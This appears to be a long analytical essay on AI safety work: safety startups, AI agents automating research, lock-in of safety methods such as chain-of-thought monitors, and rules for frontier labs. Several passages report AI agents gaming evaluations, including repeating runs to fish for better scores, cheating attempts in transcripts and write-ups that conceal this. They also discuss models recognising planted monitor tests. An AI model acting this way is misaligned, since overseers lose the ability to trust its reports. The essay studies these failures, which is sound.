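Businesses other than the AI companies can do some of this work and cover their costs by selling it. Gray Swan compares the security of leading models, EquiStamp runs evaluations, and Goodfire works on interpretability. A startup can raise money from investors who would never make a charitable grant. Its staff also learn how customers' systems work, which makes it easier to add a monitor to those of a bank or hospital. A startup can also sell the same product to several AI companies, which partly avoids the problem that each is reluctant to build tools for its rivals.

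Whether a funder should help start a safety company depends on what investors would have done. Suppose a $1 million grant launches a company whose customers then pay for another $2 million of safety work, for a total of $3 million. If there was an 80% chance that ordinary investors would have launched the same company, the grant's expected gain is 20% of that total, or $0.6 million. The same grant to research that nobody else would fund buys $1 million of work. The startup is the better choice only if its work is more than about 1.7 times as valuable per dollar, or if the chance that investors would have launched it was far enough below 80%.

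Startups also have to sell what customers want. Buyers will pay for a filter that stops jailbreaks, but probably not for a check on whether a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. A startup that begins by selling such checks may gradually move to selling filters to stay in business. Startups therefore add the most where customers will pay but no AI company has built a good product, which includes much of monitoring and testing but very little theory.

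Some critics think this kind of business does harm. They argue that AI systems' mistakes are one of the main things slowing companies down, so a better safety product lets them race ahead at the same level of risk. Defenders reply that companies race because of money and national security, and would keep racing without better monitors. Both could be partly right. A bank that distrusts AI agents might deploy them sooner once it can buy a monitor. But a company training its next model is unlikely to stop because it lacks one, and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are reasons to believe this.

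### Engineering gets cheap first

All of these calculations count people, but AI agents now do some of the same work. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. AI has since improved quickly at engineering. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, cites METR's estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

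In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both the engineering and the research. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The people who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

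More money wouldn't have helped, since both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. They understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. The AI reviewers they had access to found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

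The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, it had nearly all the same problems, so the failures weren't limited to one model.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a more measurable target. For Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on a specialised chip. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, apparently copied from earlier work, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs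 until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model was open about this in its write-up.

The follow-up is more surprising and matters more for implementation. Fable 5 still fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the original paper. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorised details of the method and also failed to match it. Much of implementation consists of getting published techniques to work, so agents can't yet do the engineering for every method, even when the instructions are available.

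Agents do far better when they have a score to improve and can try many times. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In just under nine days, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

Some safety problems also have a score that measures progress. Anthropic had nine copies of Claude research how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers had recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision in a week. The agents recovered 97% after another five days, at a cost of $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

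In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study of ten alignment failures, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for six experienced researchers, though the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. Anthropic reports that the Claude agents mostly refined methods already in the literature. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. This is new research by the definition used here, because nobody knew whether the refinements would work, but it is the kind closest to engineering.

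AI can produce deep new results, and has already proved major theorems. A computer can check every step of a proof if it is written in a suitable formal language. A theory of alignment may contain theorems, and AI agents could make these easy to prove quite soon. But someone still has to choose which theorems to prove, and no computer can yet check whether they describe the systems people are worried about.

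### What cheap labour does to the next person

AI labour can reduce the value of an extra person if it replaces people, or leave that value unchanged if it helps them. If AI multiplies everyone's output by *a*, the total good is *k* × ln(*an*), which equals *k* × ln(*a*) + *k* × ln(*n*). The first term doesn't depend on *n*, so the next person still adds about *k*/*n*. If AI instead does the work of *m* extra people, the next person adds only about *k*/(*n* + *m*).

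The table applies this to the 400 engineers and 50 theorists. The last column shows how many times as productive implementation must be, compared with theory, for the next person to add as much by doing either. The quantities of AI labour are invented.

| Effect of AI | Engineers, including AI equivalents | Theorists, including AI equivalents | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 50 | 8 |
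| Multiplies each person's output | 400 | 50 | 8 |
| Replaces mainly engineers | 4,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Replaces both on a large scale | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

The third row probably best fits someone whose main skill is writing code. But writing code is only part of an implementation job, as Shah's account of Google showed. The second row better describes an engineer who also has to get other teams to accept a safeguard, because an agent that writes code in an hour helps her without replacing her. It also better describes a theorist who has good questions and uses agents to pursue them.

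### Scarce judgement or scarce testing

One reading of this evidence is that judgement becomes the scarce resource, which favours people who can do new research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had the engineering skill but lacked a sense of when a question was worth pursuing and when an answer was good enough. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter. Replying to a reader in Import AI, Clark wrote that he was very confident about further gains in engineering, but that evidence of big new insights at the frontier of science was thin. He expected people to put more effort into the parts that AI can't yet do.

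On the other reading, agents will produce far more promising methods than anyone can test and adopt, so implementation becomes the bottleneck. A method that does well in a study may not work in production. Anthropic tried the weak-supervision study's best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and found no statistically significant improvement, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents had tended to exploit quirks of the small models and datasets they worked with. A company with a hundred such methods would have to find out which ones work on a large model, and outsiders can't do that for it.

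The two readings are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. The number of useful methods a company adopts is the number it can test at full scale multiplied by the share of those that work. Suppose agents propose 100 methods a month, the company can test 10, and 20% of the proposals would work. The company adopts two. It would still adopt two if agents proposed 200, so a person who contributes another untested proposal adds almost nothing. Doubling the company's testing capacity would let it adopt four, and so would a researcher whose judgement raised the share of tested methods that work from 20% to 40%.

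Which is harder to improve will vary by company, and testing may be getting easier too. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. So agents can run tests on a nearly full-scale system if the company lets them. But Anthropic didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further reinforcement learning, and its benchmarks leave out failures that are rare or too recent to have tests.

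Someone also has to check whether the agents cheated. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from the study of ten failures, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand because the models' claims were misleading. This checking may cost more than the agent itself, which costs $22 an hour. If a researcher costs $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to verify each hour of an agent's work, checking that hour costs $25.

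So far, the evidence that judgement is scarce seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that tests are, because agents have failed at judgement even with ample time and money, whereas the shortage of tests depends partly on how much computing power a company sets aside. But the judgement needed includes practical skill as well as the kind theorists have. People learn to tell which benchmark gains will disappear in production by putting methods into production.

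### Leaving the research to AI

Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has sketched a plan for a world in which AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027 and no company will accept a delay of more than about three months. He assumes no major breakthrough in interpretability or scalable oversight, so people have to rely on improved versions of existing methods.

At a minimum, he wants the company's security to be good enough that nobody can steal the model and the model can't copy itself out. The company must also ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research isn't secretly working against its developers, or at least can't succeed if it is. The company could then use that AI to do perhaps a century of human safety research in under a year, before it builds anything more capable.

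The plan relies on new research for its final result, but most of the human work before that is implementation. Hobbhahn's top priorities include readable reasoning, much better monitoring, security and a wide range of tests, along with research into why models scheme. He ranks fundamental work on interpretability and oversight lower because he considers it too risky when time is short. He called monitoring cost-effective but neglected, and thought every AI company should have a full team for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since expanded their monitoring a lot, so another person working on it adds less than when he wrote, at least at those two companies.

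He also suggests that researchers might prepare by writing a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out, instead of running many experiments themselves. This looks sensible given later evidence that agents are better at carrying out projects than at choosing them. To write good proposals, researchers would also have to specify what result would count as success and when to give up, because the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues judged both badly.

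AI labour might speed up safety research too late for the plan to work. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. This is partly because progress in safety research is hard to measure. Anthropic chose the problem of weak supervision because it has a clear score, and says that most alignment research doesn't. If the forecast is right, AI labour will first bring the deadline closer, and the company will have to choose to use its new researchers for safety when it could use them to get further ahead.

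The timing is also uncertain. In his moderate case, the researcher David Africa expects AI to handle tasks that take about a week by mid-2027. That would be enough to delegate open-ended experiments within an established field, but not a full research cycle from question to conclusion. Both the Epoch study and the one by Kirgis and colleagues used models that their developers have already replaced, so their results are better evidence of which skills are lagging than of how long they will lag.

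Some research projects are worth less now if AI would later do the work anyway. If there is a 60% chance that AI would solve a theoretical problem before anyone needed the answer, a human solving it first has only 40% of the counterfactual value it would otherwise have. This discount doesn't apply to work that has to be finished before anyone can trust AI to do research, such as securing the model and detecting whether it is sabotaging its experiments. AI can help with that work, but a company can't safely leave it to the system it is trying to check.

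## How early adoption can fix the wrong method in place

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a company can drop a safety method as soon as a better one appears. If companies instead get locked in to the methods they adopt, installing today's best method everywhere could delay the switch to a better one. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often lock-in happens.

### Payoffs that rise with use

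Many technologies improve as more people use them, since users find the faults and engineers fix them. Some also become more useful because others have them. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how early adoption can favour the worse technology. In his example, people choose one after another between technologies A and B, and each person's payoff depends on how many others have already chosen the same one.

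| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first person takes A because its payoff is 10 and B's is only 4. As more people do the same, A improves, while B stays at 4 because nobody is using it. If 100 people adopt A, each making the best choice available at the time, their payoffs add up to 1,450. If they had all adopted B, the total would have been 1,750.

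Establishing B also gets more expensive as more people adopt A. At the start, someone would have to pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, or 90 in total, to make B as attractive as A. Once 30 people have adopted A, this costs 180, and after 100 it costs 510, so a small subsidy at that stage would not persuade anyone to choose B.

Chance can also decide the outcome. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) models two kinds of adopter, one that prefers technology A and one that prefers B, arriving in random order. If enough of the first kind happen to come early, A improves so much that even those who prefer B choose it, and everyone does from then on. He compares this to drivers on an island where cars have just arrived and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. They will all end up on one side,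 but something as minor as a dog running into the road could determine which.

Safety methods could follow the same pattern. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought works fairly well now and improves with each month of use. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity might work far better for models that write down little of their reasoning, but only after engineers have spent years improving it in production. If every company assigns its engineers to chain-of-thought monitors, that work may never happen.

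### Reactors and video recorders

Nuclear power is the best-known serious example of lock-in. Most power reactors use ordinary ("light") water to cool the core. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) describes this design as inferior to others and attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time competing designs were ready for the civilian market, light water had too great a lead. The Navy may well have chosen correctly for submarines, but power stations have different requirements. Similarly, a monitor that suits the models of 2026 can be a poor starting point for those of 2029.

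In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue that such cases prove less than they seem to. They accept that early choices have lasting effects and that people sometimes regret them. But they see no avoidable error if nobody could have known that another option was better, or if switching from an inferior technology would cost more than it gains. They object only to the stronger claim that markets get stuck with a worse option when people know about a better one and could afford to adopt it.

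They argue that this should be rare because somebody can usually profit from fixing it. In Arthur's example, a company that owned B could pay people to adopt it early and charge later users more. It could afford to spend up to 1,750 on this, while the owner of A could spend only 1,450. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, but they count one step too many.)

Liebowitz and Margolis's main evidence is the contest between the Betamax and VHS home video formats, which others had used as an example of lock-in. Sony's Betamax had been on sale for two years and had almost the whole American market when RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977. VHS could record for four hours and Betamax for two. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax's share of the world market had fallen to 12%. Reviewers found little difference in picture quality, so despite Betamax's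 head start, customers had switched to the format that was better on what they cared about, recording time. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the claim that the standard typewriter keyboard is a costly mistake. In the mid-1990s, they knew of no convincing case of a market sustaining an error that people could have corrected.

The owner of a better technology can profit by subsidising others to switch to it, which is a good reason not to assume that lock-in is common. This argument applies less well to AI safety. Researchers usually publish safety methods for anyone to use, and most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who will never pay for the method, so there may be no owner who would subsidise the better one.

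Inside one company, by contrast, a manager can order every team to switch without waiting for strangers to coordinate. The obstacle is the disruption that switching causes. *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology* (Pérez and Ponce, 2013) models a firm that falls behind its rival while it learns a new technology, and may stay behind if the rival takes the customers the firm needs in order to learn. Such a firm can reject a technology that would leave everyone better off, or choose one that is worth less overall but brings benefits sooner. An AI company in a close race could likewise prefer a monitor it can install this quarter to a better one that takes longer. However, this mathematical model shows only that such choices are possible.

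### Four reasons early choices persist

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers lock-in for the documents in which AI companies set out how they want their models to behave. OpenAI intends its document to apply no more than three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. Forethought argues that the behaviour these documents describe could still carry over into much more powerful models through four channels, some of which also apply to safety methods.

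New models can inherit behaviour from old ones, because companies train them partly on older models' output. Filtering that output doesn't always prevent this. In one experiment that Forethought cites, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on problems, then kept only the attempts in which it didn't cheat. A second model trained on these attempts, without the instruction, still picked up the tendency, probably because the first model had considered cheating in its reasoning. Text on the internet about how AI models behave may influence later models too, though further training removes much of that effect.

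This channel matters for safety methods that change a model's behaviour, such as RLHF or inoculation prompting. If a company discovered that a training method had taught its models to conceal their intentions, dropping the method might not be enough, because the next model would still learn from the old one's text. A separate monitor or filter doesn't affect later models in this way unless the company also trains against it. Forethought has experiments to support this channel, so the evidence is better than for the other three. But it expects that companies can correct narrow, noticeable behaviours by training against them, and it is less sure about broad attitudes.

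Institutional habit can make nearly every safety method hard to replace. Rewriting a behaviour document means getting agreement again from lawyers, engineers, managers and others. The company may have adapted its training software to the old version, and after billions of conversations it knows where that version goes wrong. The people who wrote it are also proud of it. A monitor is hard to replace for similar reasons, since staff know which of its alarms to ignore and the company's safety case may cite its error rate.

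Forethought's evidence here is mostly general knowledge about large organisations. AI companies have changed some methods quickly. OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, and about a year after publishing its original constitutional classifiers, Anthropic published a design that uses much less compute. But both changes built on approaches the companies already used, so they provide little evidence about how readily a company would switch to a different approach.

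People might rely most on habit when change is most urgent. Forethought imagines AI research accelerating so much that a model's intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. The people in charge would be making many important decisions under pressure, and would probably keep the existing behaviour document as a safe default. They might keep the existing monitors for the same reason. AI could help them redesign the safeguards, but giving it that job would be dangerous if they suspected it was misaligned. Forethought acknowledges that people dispute whether AI will ever improve that fast.

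Users and developers can also resist change. OpenAI found it hard to retire its GPT-4o model because people were attached to how it behaved. Developers write software that relies on a model to refuse harmful requests, and they might have to add their own filters if the model stopped refusing them. Forethought compares this to web standards that have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. The comparison fits refusals, filters and shared testing tools such as Inspect, but it hardly fits a monitor that runs during training, because customers don't build anything on it. Apart from GPT-4o, the evidence is mostly analogy, and people haven't yet formed habits around uses of AI that don't exist.

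The last channel is public expectation. If people know that AI models don't favour the company that made them or the government of the day, a model that did would cause an outcry. Forethought thinks public expectation mostly protects behaviour the public approves of, and that it's unclear how strong this effect is. But the same expectation could occasionally protect a weak safety method. A company that had reassured the public by promising to read its models' reasoning might find it awkward to stop, even if the reasoning no longer revealed much and another method worked better. This channel is the most speculative of the four, partly because most people have never heard of this kind of monitoring.

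### When a rule names a method

Law can fix a method in place more firmly than habit can, because a company has to keep following a rule even when switching would be easy. Early practices can gradually become rules. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) set out a plan to help AI companies develop best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute doesn't want to impose requirements itself. It says it is acting now because AI progress has outpaced several of the practices that companies use to manage risk, especially during development. An AISI-backed network of institutes from ten countries and regions had completed its first guidance on evaluations that July.

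Wording chosen in one place may have effects elsewhere. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California implements its frontier AI law to influence AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

A rule can require a particular method or only a result. American agencies recommended both in a voluntary list of practices published on October 16, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They recommend a specific method, strict network allowlists, which let an AI agent connect only to approved addresses. They also recommend being able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly, but don't say how.

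OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September, also combine specific methods with a general requirement. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists specific methods, including hiding the chain of thought from automated graders and storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* places these within a more general requirement that companies document, with evidence, why it is safe to continue a training run. A company could meet that requirement with methods nobody has invented yet. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practices but expects them to evolve.

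Suppose one rule requires a second model to read every AI agent's chain of thought, and another requires a company to detect 90% of sabotage attempts. If models stopped writing down their plans, a company could still comply with the first rule, and would have to keep paying for a monitor that finds almost nothing. The second rule would force it to find a better method.

The second rule is much harder to enforce, though. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a monitor is running, but to check its detection rate she needs realistic sabotage attempts, and models may recognise the ones she plants. A company could pass with a monitor that works only on the test. Rules that require a result therefore depend on the kind of measurement that safety researchers are still struggling to provide.

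Vaguer rules avoid lock-in but may achieve little. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes a voluntary agreement with the White House under which leading AI companies will have "robust internal controls" and pay an outside auditor to check them. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes this flexibility because it considers rules written in advance often too prescriptive. But unless somebody defines "robust", an auditor has little basis for rejecting an inadequate monitor.

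*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which experts lack a scientific or technical consensus from those where they agree what to do but companies don't do it well. A rule that names a method makes sense for the second kind. Hiding the chain of thought from graders is probably of the second kind, since Anthropic and OpenAI both already had that rule when they accidentally broke it. Monitoring is mostly still of the first kind. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, so a law that required one of them by name would be premature.

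Some useful rules don't depend on any particular safety method. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the British government plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the identification and reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. A duty to report an AI's escape applies whichever method was supposed to prevent it, and the reports would help show which methods are failing.

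### Adopt now or wait a year

Fear of lock-in can become an excuse for never adopting anything, since a better method may always be a year away. While people wait, models run without protection, and a deadline may pass. People also miss what they would learn from using a method. Google's engineers found out how badly ordinary probes handle long prompts only by testing them under production conditions. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (sealing a model off from other systems) alone to contain highly capable models. That incident harmed another company, so it is better to find such faults in deliberate tests where possible.

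Suppose a company can install a monitor with an efficacy of 40% today and expects one with 60% in a year. Either would cover everything the company does. If the company waits, it has no monitor for a year and then installs the better one immediately. If it adopts the first monitor now, it will build software and procedures around it, which may delay the switch to the better one, but the old monitor will keep running until then.

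The table gives the share of the three-year risk that each plan removes. In the first column, the risk is the same every year. In the second column, models become more dangerous over time, so 5% of the risk falls in year one, 15% in year two and 80% in year three.

| Plan | Equal risk each year | Most risk in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year for the better monitor | 40.0% | 57.0% |
| Adopt now, switch on time | 53.3% | 59.0% |
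| Adopt now, switch 6 months late | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Adopt now, switch 12 months late | 46.7% | 56.0% |
| Adopt now, switch 18 months late | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| Adopt now, never switch | 40.0% | 40.0% |

When the risk is equal each year, adopting now is better unless the company never switches, in which case the two plans tie. In general, if *e₀* and *e₁* are the efficacies of the old and new methods and *W* is the wait, early adoption wins as long as the delay in switching is shorter than

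*W* × *e₀* ÷ (*e₁* − *e₀*).

In this example, the longest acceptable delay for the company is two years. A much better new method shortens that limit. If the new monitor had an efficacy of 90%, the limit would be only about ten months.

When most of the risk comes in the third year, protection in the first year is worth little, and waiting is better if the switch would be more than eight months late. The advantage of waiting is one percentage point if the switch is 12 months late, 9 points if it is 18 months late, and 17 if the company never switches. If the engineers who carry out the switch could have removed another two percentage points of the risk by doing other work, early adoption would lose its whole lead in this column even with a switch on time.

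The example so far favors waiting because it assumes the better monitor will work. Suppose it has only an even chance of working, and that a company that waits will install the old monitor if the better one fails. In the second column, waiting then removes 47.5% of the risk on average, while adopting now, with any switch made 12 months late, removes 48%. Learning from use could matter more. If the better monitor does work, and a year with the old one has taught engineers enough to raise the better monitor's efficacy from 60% to 65%, adopting now and switching 12 months late removes 60% of the risk, compared with 57% for waiting.

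### Making a method easy to replace

In the second column, cutting the delay from 18 months to 6 removes another 9.5% of the risk, so implementation work that makes switching faster can be worth a lot. The speed of a switch depends partly on the method. A company can replace a classifier that screens answers and leave the model unchanged, but to change how it filtered dangerous material out of the training data, it would have to train the model again. In October 2026, AISI reported that such filtering was effective for open-weight models of proteins but might not hold up under further training, so a developer might well want to change its approach.

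Engineers can build a training pipeline that sends each record to whatever monitor is installed and receives a score, so that replacing the monitor means changing one component. The company can compare the old monitor with a new one by using a test set of planted misbehaviour that works for any monitor, whether it reads reasoning, actions or internal activity. Such a test set also prevents a subtler kind of lock-in, in which staff judge every new method by a test designed around the old one.

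The company can also prepare alternatives before it needs them. For behaviour documents, Forethought recommends drafting a different version, consulting the people who would have to approve it, building the training data and tests, and trying it on smaller models inside the company. Similarly, the company could run a candidate monitor in the background on a small share of traffic, without acting on its alarms. This uses some computing power, but the company finds out early whether the candidate works, and its staff get used to it. Forethought also advises companies to watch for what it calls "wet cement" moments, when a new use of AI has no settled defaults yet and changing course is easiest. One example is how an agent should treat people other than its user, such as someone it is bargaining with.

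Easy switching also makes it easier for a company to remove a good safeguard. Forethought's candidates for advance preparation include a less corrigible model, meaning one less willing to accept human correction. It argues that the best future might need AI that acts more independently, but admits that this is disputed. If Forethought is wrong, having such a model ready would make it easier to rush into a bad decision. Liebowitz and Margolis cite the economist Oliver Williamson's point that people sometimes deliberately make an arrangement hard to change, to hold each other to a political bargain. A safety team that expects its company to become less careful might want its monitor to be hard to remove for the same reason.

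Engineers can partly reconcile the two aims by making it hard to run a model without a monitor but easy to replace the monitor. They could design the training software to start only with a monitor that has recently passed the company's planted tests, and to accept any monitor that has. Someone would still have to keep those tests realistic. Managers could still order the check removed, but they would have to do so openly.
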